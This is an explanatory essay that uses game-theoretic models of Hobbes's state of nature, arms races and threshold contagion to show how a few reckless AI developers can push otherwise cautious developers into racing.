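# How a Few Reckless AI Developers Can Undo Restraint Among the Rest

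## Dominators, moderates and the games they play

Companies and governments compete to develop advanced AI, and a developer that would rather go slowly may doubt that it can do so and still compete. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers models of this situation. In one family of these models, most developers would hold back if the others did, and a few would press ahead regardless. Even one reckless developer can raise the total risk by more than its own work adds, because the others may stop being cautious once they suspect that such a rival exists.

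Thomas Hobbes made this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), where he asked how people would live without a government. He thought nobody in this "state of nature" could feel safe, because people are roughly equal and even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. The most reasonable protection, he argued, was "anticipation", which meant mastering others by force or trickery before they became a threat. Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would be glad to live "within modest bounds", but they would not survive long by only defending themselves, so they invade as well.

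Hobbes made the distinction more sharply in *De Cive* (*On the Citizen*), which came out in English the same year. The temperate man allows others whatever he claims for himself, while the man of "fiery spirit" thinks himself above them and demands licence and respect. Both are willing to do harm, the fiery man out of vainglory and an inflated idea of his own strength, and the temperate man because he has to defend himself against the fiery one. In the preface, Hobbes answered critics who complained that he made all men wicked by arguing that even if the wicked were a minority, honest people would still have to suspect and anticipate, "because we cannot distinguish them".

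### Three games for two types

The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave Hobbes's two sorts of people their current names, moderates and dominators, according to *Hobbes and game theory revisited* (Eggers, 2011). In game theory, a game has players, who each choose an action, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much a player values each possible outcome. A dominant strategy is an action that is best for a player whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A player's type is its set of payoffs, which the other players may not know.

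A moderate most prefers that everyone hold back, but will not hold back alone. A dominator most prefers to exploit the restraint of others. The moderate's payoffs come from *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Moehler, 2009): 4 if both players hold back, 3 for attacking someone who holds back, 0 if both attack, and −2 for holding back against an attacker. Swapping the 4 and the 3 turns this moderate into a dominator. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player on the left.

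Two dominators play the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Dominator holds back | Dominator attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominator holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Dominator attacks** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

Attack is a dominant strategy for both players. Attacking yields 4 rather than 3 if the other player shows restraint, and 0 rather than −2 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint.

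Two moderates play the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt:

| | Moderate holds back | Moderate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate holds back** | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **Moderate attacks** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

When two moderates play, neither has a dominant strategy. The best reply to restraint is restraint and the best reply to attack is attack, so peace and war are both equilibria. The two can have peace if they trust each other.

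When a moderate meets a dominator, the game is an assurance dilemma:

| | Dominator holds back | Dominator attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate holds back** | 4, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Moderate attacks** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

The dominator attacks whatever the moderate does. A moderate who knows this gets −2 by holding back and 0 by attacking, so it attacks too. War is the only equilibrium, and it leaves the dominator with 0 as well, though mutual restraint would have given it 3. The moderate still wants peace as much as it did in the assurance game, but its opponent has changed. Moehler traces this game to an unpublished paper that Kavka wrote in 1989. Dodds and Shoemaker (2002) made the case for it in print in *Why We Can't All Just Get Along*, and Eggers finds a forerunner in a 1976 book by the political theorist Michael Taylor.

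The prisoner's dilemma cannot express the difference between dominators and moderates, because it gives every player the payoffs of a dominator, who would attack a neighbour known to be harmless. It was nevertheless the usual way to present Hobbes for a long time, and John Rawls called the state of nature its classical example. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, point out that fear explains nothing in this game, since a player with a dominant strategy need not care what the other intends. Pomona College's *The State of Nature*, a set of lecture notes, describes two people who have no wish to fight and who come to blows only because each suspects that the other is afraid. That story fits the assurance game, but the notes illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma, in which striking a peaceful neighbour is the best outcome.

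A moderate usually does not know which table applies. Suppose it believes the other player will hold back with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and attack is worth 3*p*, and the two are equal at *p* = 2/3. Moehler's moderate will therefore tolerate at most a one-in-three chance of attack. In *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, Piirimäe (2006) makes mutual peace only slightly better than exploiting the other player. A moderate is then indifferent between restraint and attack when the chance of meeting an aggressor is one in four, provided other moderates hold back.

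Both figures follow from the same fraction. Let *a* be what a moderate gains by sharing peace instead of exploiting it, and *b* what it loses by holding back against an attacker instead of fighting. The chance of attack it can tolerate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which shrinks as *b* grows. Hobbes does not fix these quantities, and Piirimäe grants that a critic could accuse him of choosing payoffs to suit the result. Even if that criticism is right, the worse it is for a moderate to be caught off guard, the fewer dominators it takes to make it strike. Hun Chung has since built a full model that includes a moderate's doubt about whom it faces, and Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, has simulated players who learn from experience.

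### Which game fits Hobbes

Scholars have used games to model Hobbes's state of nature since the late 1960s, and they disagree about which game fits. The answer affects how much a few dominators matter. Moehler thinks it is the assurance game, because of the order of Hobbes's "laws of nature", the rules that reason recommends to people who want to live. The second law asks them to give up their right to everything if others will do likewise, and the third asks them to keep their agreements. In Moehler's reading, people in the state of nature can't get past the second law because, although they are willing to disarm, they lack assurance that others are willing too. Cheating becomes a problem only after society exists. If he is right, doubt about others' willingness to disarm can lead to war even without dominators.

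Schaefer and Sohn partly accept this. They note that in *Leviathan*, Hobbes derives general war from competition and distrust before he mentions anyone who enjoys conquest, so dominators make the war worse but aren't necessary for it. But Hobbes does place dominators in the state of nature, and Moehler has to move them to an "extended" version of it to keep his game intact. Hobbes also believed he had proved that war must come, which the assurance game alone cannot show because peace is one of its equilibria.

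The English and Latin editions of *Leviathan* support different readings. Eggers emphasizes that in the English, Hobbes introduces the lovers of conquest with "also", as a further reason for anticipation. In the Latin, Hobbes replaced "also" with a word meaning "since", which made the lovers of conquest the reason. Eggers finds the Latin passage incoherent and relies on the English.

Eggers thinks no single payoff table is enough, because the game people are playing depends on who has met whom, and none of the three games explains why moderates came to distrust one another. He attributes this distrust to scarcity. Occasionally, two people need the same indivisible thing to survive. Anyone who gives way will die, and if both give way, both die, so fighting is the only chance of survival. This is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. Even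 if such contests are rare, people who know they can happen seize goods and power early to avoid ever having to win one, and from then on even peaceful neighbours look like targets.

To get from distrust to attack, Eggers also relies on the maximin rule, which is to choose the action whose worst result is least bad. In the tables above, the worst result of attacking is 0 and the worst result of restraint is −2, so a moderate who follows the rule attacks. The rule ignores how likely the −2 is, so even a moderate who was 99 per cent sure of a peaceful neighbour would attack. Eggers defends it for people who face immediate death, but he concedes that whether their attack is rational depends on probabilities and payoffs that Hobbes never gives. Moderates may well fight even without dominators, but the case that they must is weaker, and dominators add a pressure to attack that the assurance game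 lacks.

### From conquest to AI development

For an AI developer, holding back means developing more slowly or more safely, and attacking means racing. Pre-emption means that a developer that would have preferred the slower pace races because it fears a rival will pull ahead.

Developers called "reckless" may accept more risk than their rivals for quite different reasons. Suppose that racing ends either in victory or in disaster, and that holding back is worth 0. A cautious developer values victory at 10 and disaster at −100, and puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so it holds back. A rival that agrees on how likely and how bad disaster is, but values victory at 50, gets +20 and races despite knowing the danger. Another rival has the same values as the cautious developer but puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent, which makes racing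 worth +7.8, so it races too. A developer might also race without calculating, because its leaders or its government have committed it to continue whatever the figures are.

These three racers look the same from outside, but they respond to different things. Better evidence of danger could stop the developer that thinks the danger is small. It would not stop the one that already accepts the 20 per cent figure unless it pushed the estimate well above that, but a penalty for racing or a share in the winner's gains might. Neither evidence nor incentives would move a developer that never stops, so its rivals can only restrain it, outrun it or let it win. Hobbes's fiery spirit is a mixture of these types, since he both enjoys supremacy and overrates his own strength.

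It takes surprisingly little love of winning to make a dominator. Piirimäe, borrowing a formula from Taylor, supposes that players care partly about their own payoff and partly about their lead over the other player:

*U* = α(own payoff − other's payoff) + (1 − α)(own payoff)

The weight α runs from 0, for a player indifferent to rank, to 1, for a player who cares only about rank. In the assurance game above, mutual restraint is worth 4(1 − α), because nobody leads, and attacking a peaceful player is worth 5α + 3(1 − α). Attacking is better when α exceeds 1/6. In Piirimäe's examples, the threshold is 1/3 with one set of payoffs and 1/7 with another. A company that cares mainly about results, and only a little about being first, could therefore have a dominator's preferences while sincerely considering itself a moderate.

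An AI race differs from Hobbes's war because racing ahead of a rival does not kill it. Hobbes himself saw that rivalry between organised powers need not be so deadly. He wrote that kings stand like gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, yet their subjects' industry continues behind the forts and the misery of the state of nature does not follow. Eggers disregards building a reputation for peacefulness because a player who misjudges a single encounter may not survive to have another. A developer that falls behind normally survives, sees what its rival did and can respond next time. The value of that chance to respond depends on decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. If a lead of a few months decided the race, falling behind once would be nearly as final as death in the state of nature.

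A disaster may strike everyone, including the winner. In the assurance dilemma, the moderate attacks because attacking gives it 0 and holding back gives it −2. Suppose a race between two developers is so much more dangerous than a dash by one that the payoff from attacking falls below −2. The moderate then does better to hold back and lose, and the dominator gets its way unopposed. Peace would still be an equilibrium between two moderates with these payoffs, but neither would answer an attack with an attack.

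Gabriella Slomp and Manfredi La Manna proposed modelling Hobbes's state of nature as a game of chicken, in which each player would rather yield than have both fight. Eggers objects that a man who waits for his attacker may be killed before he can surrender, and Piirimäe objects that Hobbes's people find submission too shameful to bear. Neither objection applies easily to companies, and in Eggers's own account moderates give way to dominators when they do not need the prize to survive. Cautious developers may therefore race against a reckless one if they fear defeat more than disaster, or yield to it if they fear disaster more.

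## How a small chance of meeting an aggressor makes moderates strike first

Hobbes's moderates cannot tell what sort of stranger they have met, and a cautious developer may be just as unsure about its rival. Hun Chung modelled this uncertainty in *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015). Chung argued that Hobbes considered uncertainty, not selfishness, the primary cause of war, and that most earlier game theorists had missed this. In Chung's Bayesian game, players know how common each type of player is but not one another's types. Everyone may attack, even though most people would strictly prefer peace.

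### A single meeting with a stranger

Suppose that two strangers meet once. A share *q* of the population are dominators, who always attack, and the rest are moderates. Staying alive is worth *l* to a player, and a moderate who shares peace with the other player gets a bonus *p* on top (a payoff, unlike the probability *p* used earlier). If both attack, each has a one-half chance of surviving. A player who holds back against an attacker dies. A moderate's payoffs are therefore:

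| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate holds back** | *l* + *p* | 0 |
| **Moderate attacks** | *l* | *l*/2 |

Now suppose that all the other moderates hold back. A moderate who does the same gets *l* + *p* from meeting another moderate and nothing from meeting a dominator, which is worth (1 − *q*)(*l* + *p*) on average. Attacking is worth (1 − *q*)*l* + *ql*/2. The moderate survives a meeting with a peaceful player whichever it chooses, so (1 − *q*)*l* appears on both sides and cancels. Attacking is better when *ql*/2 is larger than (1 − *q*)*p*, or in other words when

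*q* > 2*p*/(2*p* + *l*)

The threshold share of dominators is again *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is *p*, the gain from sharing peace, and *b* is *l*/2, the loss from being caught off guard. If *p* is 1 and *l* is 10, the threshold is 16.7 per cent. If *p* stays at 1 and *l* rises to 98, the threshold falls to 2 per cent.

Above the threshold, a moderate does better by attacking even if every other moderate is peaceful, and it has even more reason to attack if some of them do. Attacking is therefore a dominant strategy for both types, and universal war is the only equilibrium.

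Solving the same inequality for *l* gives a "threshold of life", 2*p*(1 − *q*)/*q*, above which moderates attack. With *p* at 1, the threshold is 18 if a tenth of the population are dominators and 198 if one in a hundred are. Moderates who value their lives more are readier to fight because their lives are in danger only when the other player attacks, and in that case they have an even chance of surviving if they fight and no chance if they hold back. Valuing life more therefore increases what a moderate stands to lose through restraint without increasing the reward for it, which is still *p*.

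Schaefer and Sohn object that Chung can prove war inevitable only by assuming either a substantial share of dominators or an arbitrarily high value on life, and that Hobbes supports neither. Hobbes wrote that the pains of life can lead people to count death as a good, so he did not think survival outweighed everything else. Someone who did think so would refuse any act of kindness that carried the slightest risk, which fits poorly with Chung's view that Hobbes's argument does not require selfish people. This is a good objection to the claim that war is inevitable however few dominators there are. It is weaker against the claim that a few can be enough, since 2 per cent is already a small share and *l* = 98 is far from infinite. The bonus *p* is also only what a moderate gains by sharing peace instead of conquering a peaceful neighbour, not the whole value of peace, and it could easily be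 small beside the value of staying alive.

Peace is possible but not guaranteed below the threshold. If a moderate expects everyone to attack, holding back means certain death and attacking is worth *l*/2, so universal war is an equilibrium at any share of dominators, even zero. Peace can also be fragile long before there are enough dominators to make it impossible. Suppose *l* = 10, which puts the threshold at 16.7 per cent, and dominators make up 5 per cent of the population. A moderate needs an 83.3 per cent chance of meeting someone peaceful to justify holding back. Since moderates make up the other 95 per cent, about 88 per cent of them have to hold back. If a moderate expects more than about one in eight of the other moderates to attack, it should attack too. At 16 per cent dominators, it should attack if it expects even one in a hundred moderates to do so.

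### If hardly anyone survives the war

Chung's fighters survive half the time. A race that ended in a shared disaster might leave far fewer survivors, so it is worth extending the model by replacing the one half with a variable, *s*. Fighting back against an attacker is then worth *sl* instead of *l*/2, and the threshold share of dominators becomes

*p*/(*p* + *sl*)

With *s* at one half, this is Chung's formula. Lowering *s* to 0.01, with *p* at 1 and *l* at 10, raises the threshold from 16.7 per cent to about 91 per cent. Moderates attack first because it improves their odds. If it hardly improves them, they may as well risk peace, even when most of the people they could meet are dominators. With *s* still at 0.01 and *l* at 98, the threshold is about 50 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the original model.

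This does not remove the bad equilibrium. A moderate that is sure of being attacked will still fight, because one chance in a hundred is better than none. That changes only if the extension also drops the assumption that restraint against an attacker is fatal.

Let *r* be the chance that an AI developer survives if it holds back while its rival races. Racing then changes its odds of survival by *s* − *r*, so it lowers them if *r* is larger than *s*. Suppose, for illustration, that one reckless developer racing alone would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone, and that two racers would have a 30 per cent chance. Then *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.7. A moderate that cares only about survival holds back even if it is certain its rival will race, and the more it values life, the more firmly it holds back, which is the reverse of Chung's result. It will join the race only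 if defeat would be worse for it than the extra ten points of risk, which amount to a tenth of *l*.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) found a comparable dividing line in a bargaining game. Players respond to expected aggression with aggression if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, expecting aggression makes them less inclined to fight. For AI, this means that moderates who expect a rival to race are more inclined to race if they believe the lead would be decisive, and less inclined if they believe racing would end in disaster for everyone.

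### Moderates who differ by degrees

Everyone in Chung's population is either a dominator or a moderate, and all moderates have the same payoffs. Real moderates would presumably vary. One might attack on slight suspicion and another only when nearly certain of being attacked, although both would like peace best. Schaefer and Sohn criticise Chung for leaving out this variation. It matters a great deal because the most nervous moderates can frighten the others.

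Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, gave the standard account of how this happens. Two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs a country *c*, which only that country knows. A country that arms alone gains *m*, the value of being ahead, and one that is caught unarmed loses *d*. Its payoffs are:

| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
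| **Country arms** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **Country does not arm** | −*d* | 0 |

If *P* is the chance that the rival arms, arming is worth *m*(1 − *P*) − *c* on average and staying unarmed is worth −*dP*. The country therefore arms if

*c* ≤ *m*(1 − *P*) + *dP*

A country whose cost is below *m* is a dominator, which would arm even if it were certain that its rival would not. A country whose cost is between *m* and *d* is a moderate, which wants to do whatever its rival does. The cost can reflect more than money. Baliga and Sjöström mention a leader's other goals, the prestige of having the weapon and the approval of important supporters, which vary from country to country and are hard for outsiders to see. For an AI developer, *c* could include the safety work it would have to abandon in a race, and a more decisive lead would make *d* larger.

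Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that *m* is 0.05. Five per cent of countries are then dominators. Every country knows this, so each puts the chance of facing an armed rival at 5 per cent or more. If *d* is 0.8, a 5 per cent chance leads countries with costs up to 0.0475 + 0.04 = 0.0875 to arm. At least 8.75 per cent of countries will therefore arm, which leads countries with slightly higher costs to arm too, and so on. Each round of reasoning turns an expected share *P* of countries arming into 0.05 + 0.75*P*, or into 0.05 + 1.05*P* if *d* is 1.1.

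| Round of reasoning | Share arming if *d* = 0.8 | Share arming if *d* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 15.3% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 62.9% |
| 15 | 19.7% | 100% |

At *d* = 0.8, each round adds a quarter fewer countries than the last, and the total levels off at 20 per cent of countries. Three quarters of the countries that arm are moderates, who would have stayed unarmed if they had been sure their rivals would too. At *d* = 1.1, each round adds 5 per cent more countries than the last, and every country has armed by the fifteenth round.

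The case in which arming stops short of everyone comes from a later paper. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, allowed for countries whose cost is above *d*, so that they would not arm even if an attack were certain. These "dominant strategy doves" make up a fifth of the population when *d* is 0.8, and they act as a barrier to fear. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share that arms is

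*m*/(1 − (*d* − *m*))

This is 20 per cent for the figures above. It rises to 33 per cent when *d* is 0.9, 50 per cent when it is 0.95 and 100 per cent when it reaches 1. A small rise in the penalty for being caught unarmed can have a very large effect, even if the number of dominators stays the same. A limited race could become a general one in this way if AI developers came to think that a lead was somewhat more decisive than they had supposed.

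Reducing the number of dominators also has a different effect on either side of that line. At *d* = 0.8, cutting the share of dominators, *m*, from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the share that arms from 20 per cent to 0.5 per cent. At *d* = 1.1, the same cut lengthens the reasoning from 15 rounds to 49, but everyone still arms. If there were no dominators at all, universal restraint would be an equilibrium.

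The players do all of this reasoning before anybody has armed. They must be rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know it, and so on through every round. Fifteen rounds is a lot to expect of a cabinet or a company board, let alone 49, so a real population might stop partway. People might also reach the same outcome by watching what others do, which doesn't require this chain of reasoning.

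### Gaps in the chain

Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 paper gives a general condition for a certain arms race. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of countries whose cost is *c* or less, and suppose that *d* is higher than anyone's cost, so that there are no doves. If

*F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*

then everyone arms in the only equilibrium, however small *m* is, provided it is above zero. They call this the multiplier condition. To see where it comes from, take a country with cost *c* and suppose that all countries with lower costs arm. Its expected loss from staying unarmed is then *F*(*c*)*d*. If that is at least as large as *c*, the country arms too, and the fear passes to the next in line. If the condition fails at some cost and *m* is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which some countries stay unarmed.

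With an even spread of costs from 0 to 1, *F*(*c*) equals *c*, and the condition holds for any *d* above 1. It can fail if low-cost countries are rare. Suppose that *F*(*c*) is *c*² instead, so that only 1 per cent of countries have costs below 0.1. With *m* at 0.05 and *d* at 1.1, dominators are 0.25 per cent of the population. They alarm a few moderates, and the share arming settles at about 0.28 per cent. With an even spread, dominators made everyone arm even though they were only 0.1 per cent of the population, because the moderates with costs just above theirs were numerous enough to pass the fear on.

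The chain also breaks if nearly all countries are known to have about the same moderate cost, since a wide gap then separates them from the dominators. Chung's two types are an extreme example of such a gap, which is why his model has a threshold share of dominators below which moderates can safely ignore them. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which "greedy" states have no effect on "security seekers" if they are rare enough. So how many dominators it takes to ruin a peace depends on who else is in the population. For AI, one would need to know both how many developers were reckless and how many others were nearly as willing to race.

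Schaefer and Sohn reached a similar result with different preferences. Their players each win $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector wins $3 and the other player gets nothing. A moderate dislikes inequality, so it values an outcome at its own prize minus *k* times the gap between the two prizes. It cooperates only if the chance that the other player will cooperate is at least 1/2 + 1/(6*k*). A player with *k* below 1/3 always defects, even if it doesn't enjoy being ahead, because it minds inequality too little to give up the extra dollar.

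Suppose that *k* is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. A sixth of the players always defect, so at most 83 per cent can cooperate. Players with *k* below 0.5 need more cooperators than that, so they defect too, leaving at most 62.5 per cent. Even the players who mind inequality most would need 67 per cent, so nobody cooperates. If *k* runs from just below 1/3 to 1, even a tiny share of players who always defect causes the same collapse.

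But this result also depends on the upper end of the range. If *k* ran evenly from 0.2 to 2, about 7 per cent of players would always defect, and there would be an equilibrium in which 83 per cent cooperated. Enough strongly fair-minded people can therefore protect cooperation from a much larger group of defectors than the one that destroyed it in the narrower population. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that their conclusion needs a population that is, roughly, not too altruistic. They think this is an undemanding assumption about Hobbes's people. It is harder to judge for AI developers, since nobody has measured the distribution of *k* among them.

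Baliga and Sjöström note that no contagion occurs if one player's preferences are common knowledge. When both countries' costs are private, both are certain to arm if *m* is 0.05 and *d* is 1.1. Suppose instead that both know one of them has a cost above 0.1025. A 5 per cent chance of facing a dominator isn't enough to make that country arm. Its rival knows this, and so has no reason to arm unless it is a dominator itself. In the resulting equilibrium, the country with the known cost stays unarmed and its rival arms 5 per cent of the time.

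### What talk can achieve

Moderates who cannot recognise one another might try talking. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. A treaty that no court can enforce is cheap talk. But every country wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so it has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when the multiplier condition holds, an arms race is still certain under the most natural kind of honesty, in which the more aggressive countries say "hawk" and the more peaceful ones say "dove".

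They found a less natural arrangement that works. It divides countries into three groups by their cost of arming. The "very tough", who include all the dominators, have the lowest costs. The "fairly tough" come next, and the "normal" countries have the highest costs. The very tough and the normal both say "dove", and only the fairly tough say "hawk". Each country then acts on what it has heard:

| | Very tough rival (says dove) | Fairly tough rival (says hawk) | Normal rival (says dove) |
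|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough (says dove)** | Both arm | Both arm | Only the very tough country arms |
| **Fairly tough (says hawk)** | Both arm | Neither arms | Both arm |
| **Normal (says dove)** | Only the rival arms | Both arm | Neither arms |

No country gains by switching messages. Very tough countries say "dove" to keep their rivals unarmed, which lets them take advantage of the normal ones. Normal countries say "dove" because they mostly meet other normal countries, and saying "hawk" would lead to needless arms races. Fairly tough countries care most about matching their rival. Arming costs them so little that they won't risk being caught unarmed, but they would rather not arm if their rival doesn't. Saying "hawk" lets them know what the rival will do next, and two countries that both say it can stay unarmed because a very tough country would have said "dove". Once the fairly tough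 countries have identified themselves, they no longer spread fear from the very tough countries to the normal ones.

As dominators become rarer, the probability that someone arms falls towards zero. How rare they have to be is a separate matter. Applying Baliga and Sjöström's equations to an even spread of costs with *d* at 1.1 gives the following results, where the chance of peace without talk is always zero:

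| Share of dominators | Chance that neither country arms, with talk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 93% |

Talk helps a good deal even when dominators are fairly common, but it nearly guarantees peace only when they are very rare. Much of the remaining failure comes from normal countries being betrayed. When dominators are 0.1 per cent of the population, about 8.5 per cent of countries say "dove" and then arm. Most of them would have preferred mutual restraint, but they know that nearly 9 per cent of the countries saying "dove" will arm, and arming is cheap enough for them that they would rather arm than take that risk.

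Baliga and Sjöström compare the false doves to Hitler, who in 1935 signed an agreement he did not intend to keep, limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. Cheap talk cannot entirely prevent such betrayals without making an arms race certain, because a dominator will never reveal information that would put its rival on guard. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and arms as before. If moving first brings a large enough advantage, most players are dominators and talk helps little.

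In a laboratory version of this game, Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, found that communication reduced the use of the aggressive strategy, even when the payoffs made an arms race the only equilibrium without communication.

Talk may work less well if the players are unsure about their situation as well as each other. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two countries that do not know exactly how much military technology favours the attacker. If it favours the attacker enough, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise they are in an assurance game. Each gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the attacker's advantage. A country whose reading clearly indicates a prisoner's dilemma attacks. One with a slightly more reassuring reading worries that its rival's was less reassuring, and attacks too, which alarms a country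 with a still more reassuring reading. If the highest chance of attack that moderates can tolerate is below one in two, both countries always attack. This happens even if each is certain that they are in an assurance game and that the other knows it, because doubt remains further up the chain of what each thinks the other thinks.

Acharya and Ramsay show that letting one country send a message from a finite list makes no difference here. Letting both countries choose between two messages doesn't help either, at least if mutual restraint is so little better than exploitation that a moderate can tolerate less than a one-in-eight chance of attack. They could not prove that talk always fails, and they leave open whether a richer exchange would work. Their result differs from Baliga and Sjöström's because shared uncertainty about technology doesn't sort countries by their messages in the way that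 differences in private costs can, by giving countries different reasons for talking.

AI developers probably have both kinds of doubt. A laboratory may be unsure whether its rival is reckless, and both may be unsure how decisive a lead would be. A frank conversation about intentions could reduce the first doubt but not the second.

Messages from a third party can make matters worse. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist from one of the two countries who knows how aggressive its leader is and wants that leader to arm. The extremist has no weapons and can only make a public statement. The extremist speaks out when the leader is a moderate who would otherwise stay unarmed but whom a frightened rival could push into arming. The rival understands this and expects the leader to arm, so the rival arms too, unless the rival is a dove. The leader expects this reaction and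 arms as well.

With *m* at 0.05 and *d* at 0.8, each country arms 20 per cent of the time if there is no extremist. After a provocation, the paper's formulas imply that the leader arms for certain and the rival arms with probability 80 per cent. Silence also alarms the rival, because the extremist stays silent when the leader is already aggressive enough to arm unprompted. The rival then arms with probability 44 per cent, more than twice as often as it would without an extremist. Both countries would be better off if the extremist did not exist, but neither can safely ignore it alone, because each expects the other to react.

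Khan also tested this and found less support for the theory. More players chose the aggressive strategy in some of the treatments where a third party recommended it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Khan suggests that players may have ignored the recommendations, or may have seen the peaceful choice as the safe one and trusted others to see it the same way.

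## How aggression spreads as players learn from one another

In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, fear spreads through a chain of reasoning that rests on common knowledge, or what everyone knows that everyone else knows. Peter Vanderschraaf thought this was too much to expect of people living without a government. In *War or peace?*, he modeled them as learning from experience instead and found that a few dominators could still drive everyone to war.

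### Vanderschraaf's simulation

Vanderschraaf argued that once a population contains both moderates and dominators, nobody can work out the result in advance without unrealistic assumptions about common knowledge. His alternative, the Variable Anticipation threshold model, does not assume common knowledge. Each player in the model has a threshold and anticipates, or strikes first, when the chance of attack is above it.

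Schaefer and Sohn explain that the simulation gives players payoffs that vary at random, so moderates differ in the chance of attack they tolerate. The players meet without knowing whom they face, learn from each meeting which action yields a higher payoff, and choose their next move accordingly. The learning rule is myopic, meaning a player considers only what will serve it best now, not how its actions might influence others later.

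Dominators attack from the start and keep attacking whatever they experience. A moderate that expects little aggression begins peacefully, but it raises its estimate of the danger each time it meets an attacker. Once the estimate passes its threshold, the moderate attacks too. The players it meets can't tell that it is acting from fear, so they count it as another aggressor and raise their own estimates.

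Some of Vanderschraaf's simulations settled into peace and others into war, depending on the starting conditions. But even a small percentage of dominators was liable to produce Hobbes's war of all against all, and he concluded that war is inevitable in most realistic circumstances. His epigraph is from David Hume, who gave two reasons why other people's injustice leads him to commit his own. He imitates them, and he would be the "cully", or dupe, of his own integrity if he alone held back. Vanderschraaf describes the moderates as imitating the dominators, but Hume's second reason is closer to why they switch.

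A simple version of this kind of learning, with figures chosen for illustration and not taken from Vanderschraaf, helps to explain how so few dominators can do so much. Suppose that every moderate tolerates up to a one-in-eight chance of attack. It starts by expecting one attack in ten meetings, and gives this expectation as much weight as if it had already had ten meetings. After *N* real meetings, in *k* of which the other player attacked, it puts the chance of attack at

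(1 + *k*)/(10 + *N*)

If its first partner attacks, its estimate rises from 10 per cent to 2/11, or about 18 per cent, so it attacks in its second meeting. If its next five partners are peaceful, the estimate falls back to 2/16, or 12.5 per cent, and it stops. In a large population where everyone meets a new stranger each time, the share of players attacking develops as follows:

| Meeting | 0.1% dominators | 1% dominators | 5% dominators |
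|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.5% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 27.5% | 80.6% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 27.2% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

These moderates would tolerate 5 per cent dominators if they knew the true figure, since their limit is 12.5 per cent. But they judge by a handful of meetings, so those who happen to meet a dominator early overestimate the danger and attack. Their attacks frighten others before the first attackers have calmed down. The number of attackers roughly doubles with each meeting at first, then drops at the seventh because a single attack no longer alarms anyone by then. The drop restores peace when 0.1 per cent of players are dominators, but at 1 per cent, too many moderates have already met two attackers, and attacks increase again.

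The result also depends on how firmly the moderates hold their first opinion. If they gave it the weight of 100 meetings instead of ten, hardly any would switch, even with 5 per cent dominators. Vanderschraaf's finding that starting conditions matter is important because two populations with the same dominators and payoffs can end up at peace or at war depending on what people believed before they met.

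According to Schaefer and Sohn, any share of dominators was enough to cause war in Vanderschraaf's simulations. In the simple version above, however, 0.1 per cent was too few. The most likely explanation is that Vanderschraaf's moderates vary, so some of them will attack on very slight evidence.

### The next most nervous player

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on one person. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

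Now suppose a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1. The instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins.

The general formula is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd that is rioting at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less. If 60 per cent are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will be rioting at the next step. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Baliga and Sjöström's rounds of reasoning work in much the same way, except that their players imagine each round, while the people in Granovetter's crowd watch it happen.

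The instigator is the same in both crowds. As in the arms race, a reckless player's effect depends on how close the next most nervous players are to switching.

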